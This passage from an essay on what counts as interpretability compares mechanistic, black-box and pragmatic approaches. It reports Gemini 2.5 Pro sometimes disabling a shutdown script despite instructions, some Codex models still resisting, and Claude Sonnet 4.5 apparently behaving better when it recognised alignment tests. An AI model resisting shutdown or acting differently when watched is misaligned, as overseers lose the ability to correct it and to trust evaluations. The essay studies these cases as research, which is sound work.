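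The post sorts methods by two separate questions, whether they use the model's internals and whether their purpose is to understand:

| | Aims to understand or explain | Has another aim |
|---|---|---|
| Uses internals | Mechanistic interpretability | Work with model internals |
| Uses only inputs and outputs | Black-box interpretability | Ordinary machine learning |

The team used to work only in the top left-hand box, but now works in every box except the bottom right. Prefilling, which was very effective at extracting secrets from models, counts here as black-box interpretability. The team says the new programme isn't really mechanistic interpretability, and that it doesn't matter whether it is.

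*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes one investigation that didn't examine the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems when it was told that it would be shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. They then changed the prompt to state that the shutdown took priority over everything else, and the model complied every time.

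The result is convincing for Gemini because changing the prompt tested the explanation instead of relying on the model's own account. It may not apply to other models. The post notes that the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted under the clearer instruction.

A second case from the post did need internals. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behaviour fell to 0%, apparently because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic compared the model's activations on a pair of contrasting prompts to get a direction $v$ associated with recognising a test. They then subtracted some of it while the model worked:

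$$h' = h - c\,v$$

Here $h$ is the model's normal activity and $c$ sets the size of the change. The rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8%.

The two definitions of mechanistic interpretability classify this experiment differently. It meets both of Barez and colleagues' conditions because it changes activations and measures an effect, and they list this kind of steering as an example of an intervention. Google DeepMind puts it in the top right-hand box because its purpose was control and nobody learned in any detail how the model recognises a test.

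The experiment also shows why control is weaker evidence of understanding than prediction. As the post acknowledges, the direction might have contained something related to misbehaviour as well as to tests. If so, the change could have created bad behaviour that the model would never have shown by itself. Google DeepMind doesn't think this happened but says researchers need to check for it. Until someone does, the original model's rate in real use can only be inferred from the 8% measured in the altered model.

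Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to concentrate on fully understanding how networks work and has shifted towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The update describes a growing demand for investigations after incidents, which often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

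But the same concern for usefulness leads the two companies to different tools. In 2025, Google DeepMind called written reasoning a remarkably convenient and powerful source of information. A year later, Lindsey worries that it will become less informative as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey concludes that monitoring activations directly has become more urgent. So a ranking of methods by usefulness applies to particular models at a particular time, and someone who stopped working on internals in 2025 because reading the transcript was enough might now want to resume.

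This supports a complaint from researchers who care more about understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that studying internals takes extra work and then has to compete with simpler methods that don't need it. The methods that survive are the ones that improved a score, and they may not be the ones that taught anyone how the model works. One reader of the Google DeepMind post objected more broadly that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world, and would have fared badly under a rule that research must produce useful results within ten years. Another reader replied that most progress comes from small, practical steps.

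Google DeepMind concedes part of this. The post says that some researchers should follow their curiosity, that the team disagrees about how many, and that a proxy task can mislead. A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" would score perfectly on a test made of such cases but miss any model that lied without writing this. The team's best answer is that a proxy task can test understanding. A researcher who thinks she knows how a model works can predict the effect of a small change to a prompt, or write an adversarial example by hand and see whether it succeeds. The dollar signs that made a model classify a poodle as a piggy bank were a test of this kind.

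Usefulness alone is also too broad to define interpretation, because doubling the training data may repair a model without anyone learning why it was broken. The table therefore includes purpose as a criterion too, which means even the pragmatists need some idea of what understanding is.

### Replacing the word

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that "interpretable" and related terms have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms, so nobody can judge whether a technical property, such as having few weights, makes a model interpretable. Lipton had complained about the missing definition four years earlier and asked people to supply one, but Krishnan doubts that they need to. In her view, people who ask for an interpretable model usually want something else, such as a justification for a decision or an assurance that the model doesn't discriminate,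 and interpretation is only one way to get it. She argues that describing the problem as a lack of interpretability therefore confuses one possible solution with the problem.

Suppose a hospital's contract requires an "interpretable" model for reading X-rays. A supplier could comply by providing sharp heat maps of a kind that looks the same when all the model's weights are random. If the contract instead required the model to miss no more cases in women than in men, and to stay accurate on X-rays from the hospital's own scanners, the hospital could test both requirements and would learn more.

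*Mechanistic?* (2024), by Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, describes the same problem with the narrower term "mechanistic" and distinguishes four uses of it. The strictest technical sense requires a causal claim, while a looser one covers any study of a model's internals. The word can also refer to a particular community of researchers, which grew up alongside an older one in language processing, or to interpretability research as a whole. A probe on BERT's activations would be mechanistic in the second sense but not in the first, and in the third sense it would depend on who trained the probe. Saphra later joined Barez and colleagues, whose two conditions are close to the strictest sense.

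Replacing the word with precise questions works best when people already know what to ask. The source tag on the horse photographs is a difficult case for Krishnan, because for almost a decade nobody knew to ask about tags. Räuker and colleagues call finding unexpected flaws one of the most important reasons to study a model's internals, and no list of specific requirements can replace that search. Researchers can still make the aim precise, for example by measuring what share of planted flaws a method finds without a hint, but those who ran such tests needed the general idea first.

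More precise questions also contain ambiguous words. "Which features does this model rely on?" is much clearer than "Is it interpretable?", but researchers use "feature" for properties of a photograph, directions in activations and entries in a dictionary. Williams and colleagues argue that philosophers should therefore work alongside the field continuously instead of clarifying its vocabulary afterwards. That seems right for words like "belief" and "deception", because how researchers define them affects what they would measure.

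### One picture, one observation and one attack

The four positions differ on whether the same undisputed results count as interpretation. The picture below is the synthesised image for unit 4e:55, the observation is the pneumonia network's lower score at other hospitals, and the attack is the ring that beats KataGo.

| Result | Is it a causal account of internals? | Does it reveal the model's dispositions? | Does it help people predict, repair or control? | Which precise question does it answer? |
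|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of 4e:55 | Partly | Only indirectly | A little, for predicting the unit | What can make this unit fire strongly? |
| Pneumonia scores | No | Yes | Yes, for choosing where to use the model | Will the score hold at another hospital? |
| KataGo's ring | No | Yes | Yes for prediction, less for repair | Is there a kind of position it badly misjudges? |

Verdicts on the picture are the most mixed, although it is the only one of the three that comes from inside a network. It shows that a certain image causes the unit to fire, but not how the unit then affects the network's answer. Barez and colleagues would require someone to switch the unit off or change its activation and measure the effect. A dispositionalist would say that the picture describes a part of the network, and would care about it only if it helped predict what the whole network does. In the experiments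 with human participants, such pictures were less useful than ordinary photographs.

Conversely, the ring attack on KataGo fails the causal standard completely, yet it enabled an amateur to predict and exploit the program's mistakes. Few accounts of a model's internals have done that for a system of that strength. Someone can consistently refuse to call this interpretation, but they then have to admit that people can learn something important and general about a model without interpreting it, which makes the term "interpretation" less important.

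### Disputes about evidence

A dispute is only about a word if the two sides expect the same result from every experiment. Advocates of the causal standard and dispositionalists both expect that KataGo will lose the next time an opponent uses the ring attack, and that the attack alone won't reveal why. No measurement could settle what to call the discovery, though the choice may affect which papers a conference accepts.

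The argument over superposition involves both definitions and facts. Neel Nanda objects that Nick Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning unit is too loose, but the two could agree about every activation and still disagree about which units qualify. Whether networks pack unrelated features into shared units is a factual question, and anyone who doubts Cammarata can investigate it by looking for a later unit in InceptionV1 that recovers "car" from the dog units.

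Barez and colleagues try to keep the two apart by stating what each method assumes and how strong a claim it can support. They note, for instance, that changing a behaviour by an intervention is much weaker evidence than identifying the mechanism behind it. Researchers who do this could disagree about what to call steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 and still agree that one direction had a large effect and that the experiment did not explain the rest of the process.

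Even if researchers agreed on names, they could still disagree about which of two explanations is better when both fit the data. A second paper by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), collects standards for judging this from several schools in the philosophy of science. The physicist David Deutsch, for example, holds that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that it would no longer account for the same facts if its details were changed.

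This standard helps with unit 4e:55. The description "cat faces, car fronts and cat legs" is easy to vary. When a pool table turns out to excite the unit, someone can add pool tables to the list, and then flames. "V shapes" is harder to vary, because a round object that strongly excited the unit would count against it. That makes it the better hypothesis to test, though not necessarily the true one, since the network may compute something that people can't describe in two words.
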